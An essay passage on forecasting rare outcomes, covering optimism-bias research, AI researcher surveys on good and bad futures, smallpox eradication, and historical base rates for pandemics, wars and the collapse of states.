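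The test with good events had problems of its own. Some of the events, such as receiving a present, were so likely that people had little room to raise their estimates. Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, calculated that in the trials with good events, bad news differed from people's first estimates by an average of 13.6 points and good news by 7.3, so people had almost twice as much to correct after bad news. Garrett and Sharot ran a new experiment about everyday events in the coming month, using real frequencies centred on 50%, and found optimistic updating for both good and bad events. Marks and Baines also found this with 51 participants, though they showed participants invented averages.

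Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, tested events that are neither good nor bad. In three preregistered experiments with 300 people in total, they still found what looked like an optimism bias. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, asked 100 other people about events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks and found no bias. They also reanalysed Burton's data, including a fourth experiment, and concluded that there was little sign of a bias there either. That conclusion seems too strong, because when they pooled all 500 participants, one method of analysis gave a p-value of 0.001 and the other three gave 0.06 or 0.07.

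Both sides agree that a badly balanced set of events can make people look biased when they aren't. The experiments that avoid this problem suggest that people revise their beliefs somewhat more after good news about themselves than after bad news. But much of that evidence comes from the researchers who proposed the effect, and 19 people are too few to establish its size.

The effect may not extend to forecasts about the world. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, found that when people estimated the risk to the population, their prior beliefs could explain the asymmetry. In one study reported in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, 43% of 109 participants gave more weight to good news about the climate and 48% to bad news, and the average difference wasn't significant. The effect may also depend on circumstances.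 eLife's *Positive outlooks* describes experiments in France in which people favoured good news about their own risks in 2019 and 2022 but not during the pandemic, though each group had only about 30 people.

The findings on news and on personal risk are therefore compatible. Someone can click on stories about burglary, believe that crime is rising and still expect not to be burgled.

### Asking AI researchers about both extremes

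Several surveys have asked AI researchers to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes. This measures what they expect rather than how many worries they can list. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked how machines that could do most human jobs would affect humanity in the long run. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports average probabilities of 24% for an extremely good outcome, 28% for a good one, 17% for a neutral one, 13% for a bad one and 18% for an extremely bad one. Technical researchers were more hopeful. Highly cited AI researchers gave good and extremely good outcomes a combined 60%, compared with 41% from people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI.

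*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a much larger survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in 2023. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

Calling respondents optimists or pessimists leaves out much of what they believe, because 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely, 48% still gave an extremely bad one at least a 5% chance, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave an extremely good one at least a 5% chance.

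The form of the question may also have affected the answers. Another question in the same survey was only about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. Extinction shouldn't be more likely than all extremely bad outcomes together, since it is one of them. Seeing a list of five outcomes may lead people to give more probability to the good ones, much as people were less gloomy when asked an open question about the future than when asked to list their hopes and worries separately. But the wording differed in other ways, and the equal medians suggest that the difference in means comes mainly from people who gave high probabilities.

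*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard answered a version of the extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. People who attend an event on AI risk are not a random sample of the public, and AI had advanced considerably since 2023. The question covered only catastrophe, so the answers don't show whether the audience also expected enormous benefits.

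A 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had a better sample of the public. In it, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The question measured whether people expected the effect to be good or bad, not how extreme they expected it to be. All of these surveys predate the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, which may have made people more or less optimistic.

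### Smallpox and four explanations

Smallpox was still killing about two million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. The last person to catch it naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Some informed people had expected eradication to fail. The microbiologist René Dubos wrote in 1965 that eradication programmes would end up as curiosities on library shelves, like all social utopias.

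The eradication of smallpox was one of the best things to happen in the twentieth century, but few people would think of it as quickly as they think of a war. One possible reason is that harm is often sudden while benefits accumulate slowly. A house that took a year to build can burn down in an hour. Smallpox cases fell over a decade, and the benefit since then has been deaths that didn't happen. At the 1967 death rate, a newspaper could have reported every morning since 1980 that eradication had prevented about 5,500 deaths the day before.

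This probably explains much about the news, since a daily paper reports what changed in a day. But it doesn't fully explain what people imagine. Americans listed more worries than hopes for their country's near future and also for its distant future, even though slow gains would have had time to add up by then. And if speed is what matters, people should overlook slow harms too, such as deaths from smoking. Benefits can be so gradual that they barely show in the records, as with penicillin's effect on American deaths from syphilis.

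Another explanation is that benefits may depend on knowledge nobody has yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can scientifically predict how knowledge will grow. Anyone who could predict the content of a discovery would already have made it. A person in 1890 could imagine an epidemic, because epidemics had happened before, but not an X-ray.

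Popper's argument applies equally to harmful inventions, since nobody in 1890 could imagine an atomic bomb either. It creates an imbalance only if the worst events need less new knowledge than the best ones, which is plausible for plagues, famines and wars but less so for disasters caused by new technology. The argument also applies more to methods than to results. Edward Jenner, who introduced vaccination, wrote in 1801 that it must end in the "annihilation" of smallpox. He could picture the result 176 years before the last natural case, but not how people would achieve it. The eradication campaign relied on a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat, and on a method that William Foege used in Nigeria in late 1966, when he was short of vaccine. His team found each case and vaccinated the people around it instead of trying to vaccinate everyone.

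Descriptions of very good futures also tend to put readers off. Karnofsky argued in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021) that utopias sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because everyone seems to live the same way, and alien because so much that readers value about their present lives is missing. Descriptions of ruined cities don't have this problem, because readers agree that they wouldn't want to live there.

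This explains why people rarely describe whole ideal societies, but it has little bearing on smallpox, since nobody finds a world without the disease dull or misses it. Many of the best surprises likewise remove something bad and leave people to live as they like, so a forecaster can describe them without describing a utopia. Still, Dubos compared eradication to a utopia when he dismissed it, which suggests that people can reject even a modest goal because they associate it with utopias.

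Finally, people seldom catalogue windfalls the way they catalogue catastrophes. Researchers keep databases of earthquakes, epidemics and wars, with dates and death tolls. The AI Impacts collection of sudden technological jumps is one of the few comparable lists of gains, and it records performance but not whether anyone was better off. Such lists are rare partly because windfalls are harder to count. A clerk can count the people who died of smallpox in 1967, but to count the deaths that eradication prevented in 2026, someone has to estimate how many people would have caught the disease if the campaign had failed. The lack of such lists could easily mislead a forecaster looking for base rates. It is less likely to have affected the students who listed hopes and worries in a minute, since few of them would have been thinking of a disaster database.

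No experiment has compared these four explanations directly. A researcher could ask people to imagine sudden benefits and gradual harms, as well as the usual sudden harms and gradual benefits, or have one group read a catalogue of windfalls first. For now, the difference in speed between harms and benefits seems to best explain what gets reported, and the lack of catalogues of windfalls seems to best explain what forecasters overlook.

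### Equal odds, unequal precaution

A forecaster who finds good and bad surprises equally likely can still have good reason to spend more effort on the bad ones, if preparing for them makes more difference. Suppose a town faces a 1% chance each year of a flood that would cost it $100 million, and a 1% chance each year that a mining company will find lithium nearby, which would bring the town $100 million. A flood wall would prevent 90% of the damage, so it is worth up to 0.01 × 0.9 × $100 million, or $900,000 a year. A plan for using the lithium money well might make the windfall 10% more valuable, so it is worth up to $100,000 a year. If each costs $500,000 a year, the town should build the wall and skip the plan.

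In general, preparation is worth p × S × d, where p is the probability of the event, S is what is at stake and d is the share of S that preparing in advance can change. In the example, only d differs between the flood and the lithium discovery. The town can't build a wall once the water is rising, but it can start planning the day after the company finds lithium. As with the wall, people have to pay for vaccine stocks, fire insurance and food reserves before they know whether they will need them.

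Losses are also often harder to reverse than missed gains. If the company fails to find the lithium this year, the lithium will still be there next year, but people who drown in the flood can't be brought back. Human extinction is the extreme case, because it would also end every later chance of a good outcome. A loss of money can also matter more than an equal gain. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption in economics, losing half of one's wealth reduces well-being by 0.69 units, while gaining the same amount raises it by only 0.41.

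Even so, good outcomes deserve some attention, because some benefits also have to be paid for in advance. If the company could find the lithium only after the town had paid for a geological survey, d would be close to 1, and the survey would be worth up to $1 million a year, slightly more than the wall. Smallpox eradication was a benefit of this kind, since it wouldn't have happened without a campaign. The intensified campaign cost about $300 million. At the 1967 death rate, that is roughly $150 for each death eradication prevents in a single year.

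Delaying a benefit can also do permanent harm. The Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide in 1958, and the WHO adopted the goal the next year, but the WHO provided little money until 1967. Smallpox killed millions of people in between. Eradication was only postponed, but those deaths were as permanent as deaths in a flood. Similarly, when a regulator delays a good drug for fear of side effects, people can die waiting for it. They are harder to imagine than the people the side effects would have harmed, but their lives are worth just as much.

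Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argued in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) that people who study humanity's long-term future should pay attention to its best possibilities as well as its worst. They defined an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, and an "existential eucatastrophe" as an event that greatly increases it. Existential hope is the chance of a eucatastrophe, a word they took from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for a sudden happy turn in a story.

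These definitions depend on expected value, so an event can qualify even if no one's life visibly changes that day. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of a future worth 100 units and otherwise gets nothing, for an expected value of 50. A treaty that raised the chance to 90% would raise the expected value to 90, and might well count as a eucatastrophe even though it only made a disaster less likely. Preventing catastrophes and pursuing good outcomes therefore overlap. But avoiding catastrophe doesn't guarantee that people will achieve goals such as curing a disease or ending poverty, and someone who looks only for threats may never ask what achieving them would require.

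### Keeping probabilities apart from priorities

A town that spends more on floods than on lithium does so because of d, not because floods are more likely, and the probability of a flood should remain 1%. If a cautious official wrote down 5% "to be safe", the wall would seem to be worth up to $4.5 million a year, five times its real value, and the town might spend money on it that would have paid for the survey. The official would have counted the seriousness of a flood twice, first by raising the probability and again by multiplying it by the damage.

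People seem to overestimate the chances of severe outcomes. Severity is a reason to take more precaution, but it doesn't make an outcome more likely. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) ran five studies of whether people think misfortunes are less likely to happen to them than to others. After removing the statistical artefacts, they found no evidence of such optimism. In two of the studies, people overestimated the chances of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

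The opposite mistake is to treat a low probability as a reason to do nothing, which Rabi warned against in his reply to Fermi's estimate of ten per cent. The AI researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but still gave an extremely bad one at least a 5% chance, could consistently support spending more on preventing disasters than on planning for success. Whether they should depends on how much difference that spending would make, which the survey didn't cover.

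Forecasters can guard against both mistakes by writing down the probability before anyone discusses what to do, and by asking whether they would change it if the same event did half as much damage. If they would, and the damage is not evidence about how often the event happens, part of their estimate is a judgement about priorities. They can also score their forecasts against what happened. If events that a group gave a 5% chance happen only 1% of the time, its probabilities are too high, even if every precaution it recommended was worth the money.

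## Death tolls of past pandemics, wars and famines as base rates

A town can estimate its yearly chance of a flood from river records. The closest equivalent for disasters that kill a noticeable share of humanity is a list of past death tolls. Jacob Steinhardt made one in *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, using Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He divided each death toll by the world population when the event began.

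### From a list of disasters to a yearly probability

Steinhardt found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, including 33 wars, 28 famines and 15 epidemics. Seventeen of the 85 killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, and 11 of those happened after 1500. Eleven events in about 520 years is a rate of 2% a year, which implies a 40% chance of at least one in the next 25 years.

He estimated the frequency of deadlier events from the distribution of death tolls. Among events that kill more than 1% of humanity, those that kill ten times as large a share are about a tenth as frequent. Events that kill at least 10% should therefore have a 0.2% chance of happening each year, and about a 5% chance (1 − 0.998²⁵) of happening within 25 years.

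Eleven disasters is a small sample, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 4% a year, assuming disasters strike independently. The estimate for 10% death tolls is even less certain, because a rate of 0.2% a year implies only about one such event since 1500.

Disasters also cause one another. Famine helped to start the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, and drought, hunger and disease caused many of the deaths that followed. Steinhardt's list includes it twice, once as a war and once as a famine. If disasters cluster, the average rate stays the same, but more decades have few disasters and more have many. Steinhardt tested for clustering in the decades from 1500 to 1900 and found none, though with so few events he could have missed a moderate amount.

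Old chronicles leave out an unknown number of disasters, so the past rate may have been higher than 2% a year. The present rate could still be lower than 2% if people have become better at preventing disasters.

### The quiet since 1950

In the first half of the twentieth century, nine famines, five wars and two epidemics each killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Steinhardt counts only one famine (the Great Chinese Famine of 1959–1961), one war (the Korean War) and one epidemic in the second half.

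The first half of the century was exceptionally bad. Had it been typical, a fall from 16 events to three would be very unlikely by chance. But Steinhardt's list has 51 such events since 1500, about one a decade. At that rate we would expect about five in fifty years, and there would be roughly a one in four chance of three or fewer. No disaster since the Chinese famine has killed 1% of humanity within a decade, but that could also be luck. If the chance of such a disaster is 2% a year, there is a 27% chance of going 65 years without one.

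The reasons famines and wars have declined are more informative than the number that have occurred. Farmers now grow and store much more food, which Steinhardt hopes is a lasting improvement. He attributes the decline in wars to American dominance, which he thinks may be ending. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits curves to war deaths from 1400 to 2000 and concludes that, going by the past, the answer is no. But nuclear weapons existed for only the last 55 of those 600 years, so the record provides little evidence about what a war between nuclear powers would do.

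For epidemics, the size of the decline depends on the list used. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) lists 13 epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths between 1900 and 1960, and only one between 1960 and 2015. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists at least four in the later period: the Hong Kong flu of 1968, smallpox in India in 1974, the swine flu of 2009 and Ebola in West Africa. It also lists HIV/AIDS, which it dates from 1920, with 30 million deaths.

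Base rates per year may also mislead if disasters track economic growth. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous 1,900 years, so disasters that kept pace with growth would be far more frequent per decade now, but Steinhardt saw no sign of that.

### Steinhardt's estimate for AI

Steinhardt then made a personal forecast, which he had published by December 2023. He started with the 5% chance that some event would kill at least a tenth of humanity within 25 years and added 10 percentage points for AI.

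He argued that past catastrophes mostly came from huge natural events, from organisms that copied themselves and spread among unprepared victims, or from coordinated groups of people seeking land or power. AI can copy itself and adapt to new data, and developers could train it to coordinate in much larger groups than humans can. It could also cause unrest by putting people out of work. But he also noted that no earlier technology had directly caused a catastrophe by his definition, and that AI might help prevent famines.

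Steinhardt's death tolls support the 5%, but the extra 10% comes from the analogy. How much to add depends on whether AI is classed with new technologies, which would add almost nothing, or with new diseases and invading armies, which might add a lot. The record of technology is also debatable, since ocean-going ships carried smallpox to the Americas. His numbers can't show which class AI belongs in, and his list includes no machine that acted on its own.

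### Four centuries of epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) studied only epidemics, using a method their team had developed for extreme weather. They compiled 395 epidemics from between 1600 and 1945. They stopped at 1945 because they wanted to know how severe epidemics become without the vaccines and drugs that ended many later outbreaks. They had death tolls for 182 epidemics, knew that another 108 had each killed fewer than 10,000 people, and had only dates for the other 105.

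One measure of an epidemic's intensity is its deaths divided by its duration and by the world's population when it began. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 killed about 32 million people over three years, in a world of just under 1.9 billion, so its intensity was about 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. A slow epidemic has a low intensity even if it eventually kills as many people.

They then fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values. Among epidemics above a threshold μ of 0.001 deaths per thousand people per year, the share with an intensity of at least i is (1 + ξ(i − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ). The fit gave ξ = 1.40 and σ = 0.0113. About 38% of the epidemics were above the threshold. For i = 5.7, the formula gives 0.92%, and 38% of that is 0.35%, so about one epidemic in 285 should be at least as intense as the 1918 influenza. The tail is heavy,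 so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare.

The yearly chance also depends on how many epidemics begin each year, which varied ninefold. Around 1918, the chance of an epidemic that intense was 1.1% a year, or once in 91 years. In 2000–2019 it was 0.25% a year, or once in 400 years (95% confidence interval 332 to 489 years). Dividing these chances by 0.35% gives about three new epidemics a year around 1918 and 0.7 a year in 2000–2019.

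A repeat of 1918 is thus less than a quarter as likely now as it was then, though headlines about this study may not have conveyed this. The 400-year figure also combines the severity of epidemics before antibiotics with the number of outbreaks since antibiotics became available.

Marani and colleagues expect the number of outbreaks to rise as people disturb more animal habitats. If that number tripled, the recurrence time would fall to 127 years. Fortune's *These 4 lethal viruses could fuel the next pandemic, new research says* reports a projection that deaths from a few viruses that jump from animals to people, including Ebola and Nipah, will rise twelvefold by 2050. But these viruses have so far killed far fewer people than influenza, so even a twelvefold rise would not necessarily make a pandemic like that of 1918 much more likely.

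### A 38% chance or an 82% chance

Marani and colleagues also calculated how likely a person is to experience a pandemic like Covid-19 in their lifetime. If an event has a recurrence time of T years and the risk stays constant, the chance of it happening at least once in 100 years is 1 − (1 − 1/T)¹⁰⁰.

They estimated a recurrence time T of 59 years for a pandemic as intense as Covid-19, which had about 2.5 million reported deaths a year. Without lockdowns and other precautions, they reasoned, Covid-19 might have killed eight times as many people, and a pandemic of that intensity has a recurrence time of 209 years. The chance of at least one such pandemic in a 100-year life is about 82% for the 59-year event and 38% for the 209-year one.

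Press accounts mixed the 59-year and 209-year figures. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, the World Economic Forum (2021) and INDY Week all reported that a pandemic like Covid-19 has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and that someone born in 2000 therefore had a 38% chance of experiencing one. The 2% comes from the 59-year figure, since 1/59 is 1.7%, and the 38% comes from the 209-year figure. Two of the three added "by now", which applied the probability for a century to only 21 years. By coincidence, 2% a year for 21 years gives about 35%, so a rough check wouldn't have revealed the error. Marani and colleagues' own summary added to the confusion by giving 38% for pandemics "similar to COVID-19" without mentioning the eightfold adjustment.

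The 59-year recurrence time is based on reported deaths, which were far too low. The World Health Organization estimated 14.8 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier trends) in 2020 and 2021, or 7.4 million a year. On Marani and colleagues' curve, a pandemic of that intensity recurs roughly every 110 years on average, and the chance of at least one in a century is about 60%.

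Duke-NUS also mentions a calculation, which Marani's team left out of the paper, that projects a pandemic killing everyone within about 12,000 years. The calculation extends the curve to an intensity about 175 times that of 1918, and four centuries of records don't show whether the curve holds at that intensity.

### Is there an average pandemic?

Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19. The average death toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000. The Black Death killed 137.5 million people, about 39% of the total. They concluded that the average past death toll is meaningless as a guide to the risk.

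Cirillo and Taleb's argument depends on how quickly epidemics become rarer as death tolls rise. In a power law, the share of epidemics that kill more than x people is proportional to 1/x^α. They estimated α at about 0.62 for the largest epidemics, so doubling the death toll makes an epidemic about 65% as common. Epidemics with two to four million deaths therefore add about 1.3 times as much to the mean as those with one to two million, and each further doubling adds 1.3 times as much again, so the mean is infinite. This happens whenever α is 1 or less, and the average of any real sample then tends to keep growing as larger events occur.

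No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb rescaled the death tolls to put the world's population at infinity, fitted the curve, and converted the result back. This gave a "shadow mean" of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, compared with a mean of 13.9 million in the records. They want governments to plan for extremes, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes, and to stop comparing epidemics with falls from ladders.

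In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), the physicist Álvaro Corral disputed the evidence for a power law, showing that a log-normal distribution fits the same 72 epidemics equally well. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve, and the mean is finite. When Corral ran Cirillo and Taleb's tests on simulated sets of 72 log-normal epidemics, the results looked just like those for the real ones.

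Corral also found that α rose from 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 for those above 360,000, and passed 1 for the very largest, which implies a finite mean. α would stay constant under a true power law, but it drifts like this under a log-normal distribution. The 21 largest epidemics fit a power law well enough, but so did the largest ones in his log-normal simulations.

Corral also criticized the list's coverage. It includes only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but he counted eleven from 2008 onward. An old Spanish source records ten more epidemics that each killed over 10,000 people. He also questioned pooling medieval epidemics with modern ones, since they spread differently and people can now do more to contain them.

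The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two colleagues objected that studying only large epidemics is selection bias, because tens of millions of outbreaks must have killed just a couple of people each. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, replied that extreme-value statistics is supposed to use the extremes, because they hold the information about the tail. They also drew nine random sets of 30 epidemics from the 72 and got a similar α each time.

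Taleb and colleagues are right that they don't need records of small outbreaks, just as an engineer estimating how high floods get doesn't need records of minor ones. But choosing random subsets of a list can't reveal what is missing from it, so their check doesn't answer Corral. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of α is also less precise than their conclusion suggests. Its standard error is large enough to allow a value above 1, as they acknowledged in a footnote.

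*Moments of undersampled distributions* (Corral, 2024) kept α at 0.62 and changed only how the curve ends as it approaches the world's population. The mean death toll for epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people ranged from 2.7 million to 30 million, depending on the ending. Cirillo and Taleb's method gave a mean near the top of that range because it concentrates probability close to the world's population. In a simple approximation of their method, about one in 700 of these epidemics kills everyone, which adds 11 million to the mean. Corral concluded that 72 epidemics are too few to choose between the endings, and therefore too few to establish the mean.

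Cirillo and Taleb are therefore still right that the average is a poor guide, though for a somewhat different reason from the one they gave. Even with the log-normal curve, Corral calculated that an epidemic that has killed a million people should be expected to kill 109 million. A forecaster is better off asking how likely an epidemic is to pass a given size, which is easier to estimate than the average and usually more useful.

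### Simulating next year

A newer estimate relies less on the historical list. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of the next year in which influenza viruses and new coronaviruses could jump from animals to people and spread through a model of the world's population, travel and health systems.

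| Deaths worldwide | Chance in one year | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 6.3% | 80% |
| At least 10 million | 4.2% | 66% |
| At least 25 million | 2.6% | 48% |
| At least 100 million | 0.6% | 14% |

Their best-known conclusion is that a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 has a 2–3% chance of starting in any year, so such pandemics aren't once-in-a-century events. That range is hard to reconcile with their other results. In the simulations, 2–3% a year corresponds to roughly 20 to 35 million deaths. Covid-19 had 6.5 million reported deaths by the end of 2022 and perhaps 11 to 12 million direct deaths in its first two years. The simulated chance of tolls that size is more than 4% a year.

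The simulations average 2.5 million deaths a year, and the 1.4% of events that kill more than 50 million people account for 68% of the total. But the far tail is much thinner than the one Cirillo and Taleb estimate. A pandemic with 220 million deaths is about six times as rare as one with 100 million, while with an α of 0.62 it would be less than twice as rare. Madhav and colleagues warn that their assumptions about how people behave may fail in a pandemic that large, since governments might impose mass quarantines or societies might collapse.

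The three methods give roughly similar estimates of how often to expect a pandemic as deadly as that of 1918. The 1918 influenza killed about 1.7% of humanity, equivalent to more than 130 million people today. The simulations produce a toll that high about once in 280 years, compared with once in 400 years for Marani and colleagues. Four of the 17 deadliest events on Steinhardt's list were epidemics, which implies a death toll of 1.7% about once in 360 years. I wouldn't give this agreement too much weight, because all three methods draw on the same few pandemics, especially 1918.

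### The Black Death, 1918 and Covid-19 as yardsticks

The Black Death shows that a disease can kill a large share of humanity, but the share is very uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb list between 75 and 200 million deaths in a world of 392 million people, or 19% to 51%. Ord's range of 5% to 14% would mean about 20 to 55 million deaths in a world that size. Cirillo and Taleb tested their results by changing every death toll by up to 20%, which is far less than the disagreement about the Black Death, the largest of them. The plague's dates also affect whether it belongs on Steinhardt's list of events that killed 1% of humanity within a decade. Cirillo and Taleb's dates of 1331 to 1353 would make it too slow, but many historians start it in the 1340s.

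Cirillo and Taleb's middle figure for the plague, scaled to today's population, would be 2.7 billion deaths. This illustrates the plague's size but is not a forecast of what the same bacterium would do now, because antibiotics cure most cases if doctors give them early, and cities have far fewer rats and fleas. Amesh Adalja, a physician at Johns Hopkins, told Bender in *What would happen if a pandemic killed 10 percent of humans?* that future pandemics are unlikely ever to reach such a toll.

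The 1918 influenza is a better guide to natural pandemics, and people cite it to show that a pandemic can kill tens of millions even in an age of modern science. Estimates of its toll also vary widely, from 17 to 100 million. The recurrence time of 400 years assumes 32 million deaths. The same curve gives about 250 years for 17 million deaths and about 900 years for 100 million, a much wider range than the published confidence interval. Doctors in 1918 had no influenza vaccine, and no antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that killed many of the patients. The war also crowded soldiers into camps and ships. A virus as dangerous to untreated patients as the 1918 one would probably kill a smaller share of people today, at least where hospitals could cope.

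Some people cite Covid-19 to show that severe pandemics are common, and others to show that the modern world can survive one with losses far below those of 1918. The 1918 influenza killed about nine times as large a share of humanity as Covid-19, if we count 32 million deaths for the influenza (1.7%) and the 14.8 million excess deaths of 2020 and 2021 for Covid-19 (0.19%). Madhav and colleagues call the comparison with 1918 a false equivalency because the influenza killed up to 5% of humanity and Covid-19 only 0.08%. Their figures imply a ratio of about sixty because they use the highest estimate for 1918 but only the reported deaths for Covid-19.

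The gap between reported and excess Covid-19 deaths varied widely by country. Excess deaths were about ten times reported deaths in India but only about 1.1 times in the United States. If deaths in a modern pandemic can be this hard to count, the precise-looking tolls of seventeenth-century plagues deserve some suspicion. Covid-19 passes the 0.1% threshold for Steinhardt's list only if he counts excess deaths.

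Modern medicine can lower a pandemic's death toll, but modern travel can raise it by spreading disease faster. In 2003 one guest at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten others with SARS, and six of them boarded international flights. Within days of the first reported case in Hong Kong, there were outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto, whereas the Black Death took years to cross Europe. Taleb and colleagues argue that the world's connections make the intervals between past pandemics a poor guide to the present. They also point out that by the nineteenth century Mediterranean ports routinely held travellers in quarantine, even when there was no particular threat. Governments could do so again, and researchers can now share a virus's genetic sequence faster than the virus can travel. Whether these defences outweigh the effect of faster travel probably depends on how early someone notices the outbreak.

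Engineered pathogens are harder to compare with anything in the historical record. A natural disease that kills too fast tends to run out of people to infect, but someone designing a weapon could try to combine a high death rate with easy spread and a long period without symptoms. None of the epidemics in Marani and colleagues' data came from a modern laboratory, and Madhav and colleagues excluded bioterrorism and laboratory accidents. A forecaster has to add these risks separately, using evidence such as how many laboratories handle dangerous viruses, how often they have accidents, and how many people could build a pathogen.

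## Databases of state failure and societal crisis

Forecasters also cite the fall of Rome and other empires to show how badly things can go. These cases are harder to count than deaths in an epidemic, because historians can agree that Rome fell but disagree about what ended, when it ended and who was worse off.

### What counts as a collapse

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse as a rapid, significant loss of social and political complexity. Its signs include weaker central control, less specialised work and smaller differences in rank. *The risk of climate ruin* cites this definition alongside Jared Diamond's, which also covers a drastic fall in population. A plague that halved a kingdom's population but left its government intact would be a collapse under Diamond's definition but not under Tainter's.

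*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) lists the start and end dates of more than 440 states over about 5,000 years. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, defines a state as a set of central institutions that extract resources from the people of a territory and impose rules on them. In his list, the end of a state may be a complete breakdown, a change of political form, or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk warns users that not all of these endings were collapses or disasters. It also describes a stricter version of the dataset, which counts only losses of independence lasting more than 25 years.

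The base rate depends heavily on the definition. The table applies three definitions to Rome, from the founding of the Republic in 509 BC to the Ottoman conquest of Constantinople in 1453.

| What counts as an ending | Endings | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| A change of imperial dynasty | About 20 since the first emperor | About 75 years |
| A change of political form or the loss of a capital | Four: 27 BC, AD 476, 1204 and 1453 | About 490 years |
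| A large loss of population and technical skill | One in the west after 400, and perhaps one in the east in the 600s | 1,000 to 2,000 years |

The yearly rate is therefore about 1.3% by the first definition and 0.1% or less by the third. Someone who combines the first row's frequency with the third row's severity will overestimate the danger more than tenfold. Even the worst of these endings was slow. Kirkus Reviews' *GOLIATH'S CURSE*, a review of Kemp's 2025 book, repeats his point that an Italian peasant might not have noticed the empire falling apart.

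MOROS also leaves out many well-known cases, including the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation, Minoan Crete and Rapa Nui (Easter Island). They were among 30 societies that Kemp excluded because their dates were too uncertain or it wasn't clear that they were states.

### Do states become more fragile with age?

A hazard rate is the chance that something will end in the next year, given that it has lasted until now. If 200 states reach the age of 150 and one ends within a year, the hazard rate at that age is 0.5%. Hazard rates can rise or fall with age. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, a person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* finds that a Roman emperor's risk of a violent death fell during roughly the first thirteen years of his reign, then jumped, then fell again.

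*The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by the ecologist Marten Scheffer, Kemp and four others, estimated the hazard rate for states from the lifespans of 324 premodern states in MOROS. The risk of a state ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off, which allowed a few states to survive for much longer. An earlier study by Samuel Arbesman had found a constant risk, but it covered only 42 empires, all from before AD 600.

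Scheffer and colleagues found a similar pattern among 291 societies in Seshat, a large database of world history. This is weaker support than a fully independent database would give, because Seshat was one of the sources for MOROS. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states lose resilience as inequality grows, the environment deteriorates or institutions take more from the population. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes a possible example of this loss of resilience among the Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest, who went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and took longer to recover each time.

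The low risk for young states could partly reflect gaps in the historical sources. Chroniclers may never have mentioned a kingdom that lasted eight years, and someone compiling a list of empires would probably leave it out. *Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025), a database of more than 1,600 states and other political units, includes only those that lasted at least 50 years, with rare exceptions. Anyone who calculated hazard rates from it would find almost no risk in the first 50 years, whatever the true risk was. But missing short-lived states can't easily explain why the risk in MOROS keeps rising between the ages of 100 and 200.

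The levelling-off is also ambiguous. Suppose half of all new states have a constant 1% risk of ending each year and the other half a constant 0.25%. The average risk starts at about 0.63%. After 200 years, most of the fragile states have ended and the average risk among the survivors is about 0.39%, although no state has become safer. The same sorting could hide a risk that keeps rising in every state, so a flat average doesn't show that a state's risk stops rising with age.

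### Kemp's explanation for short-lived empires

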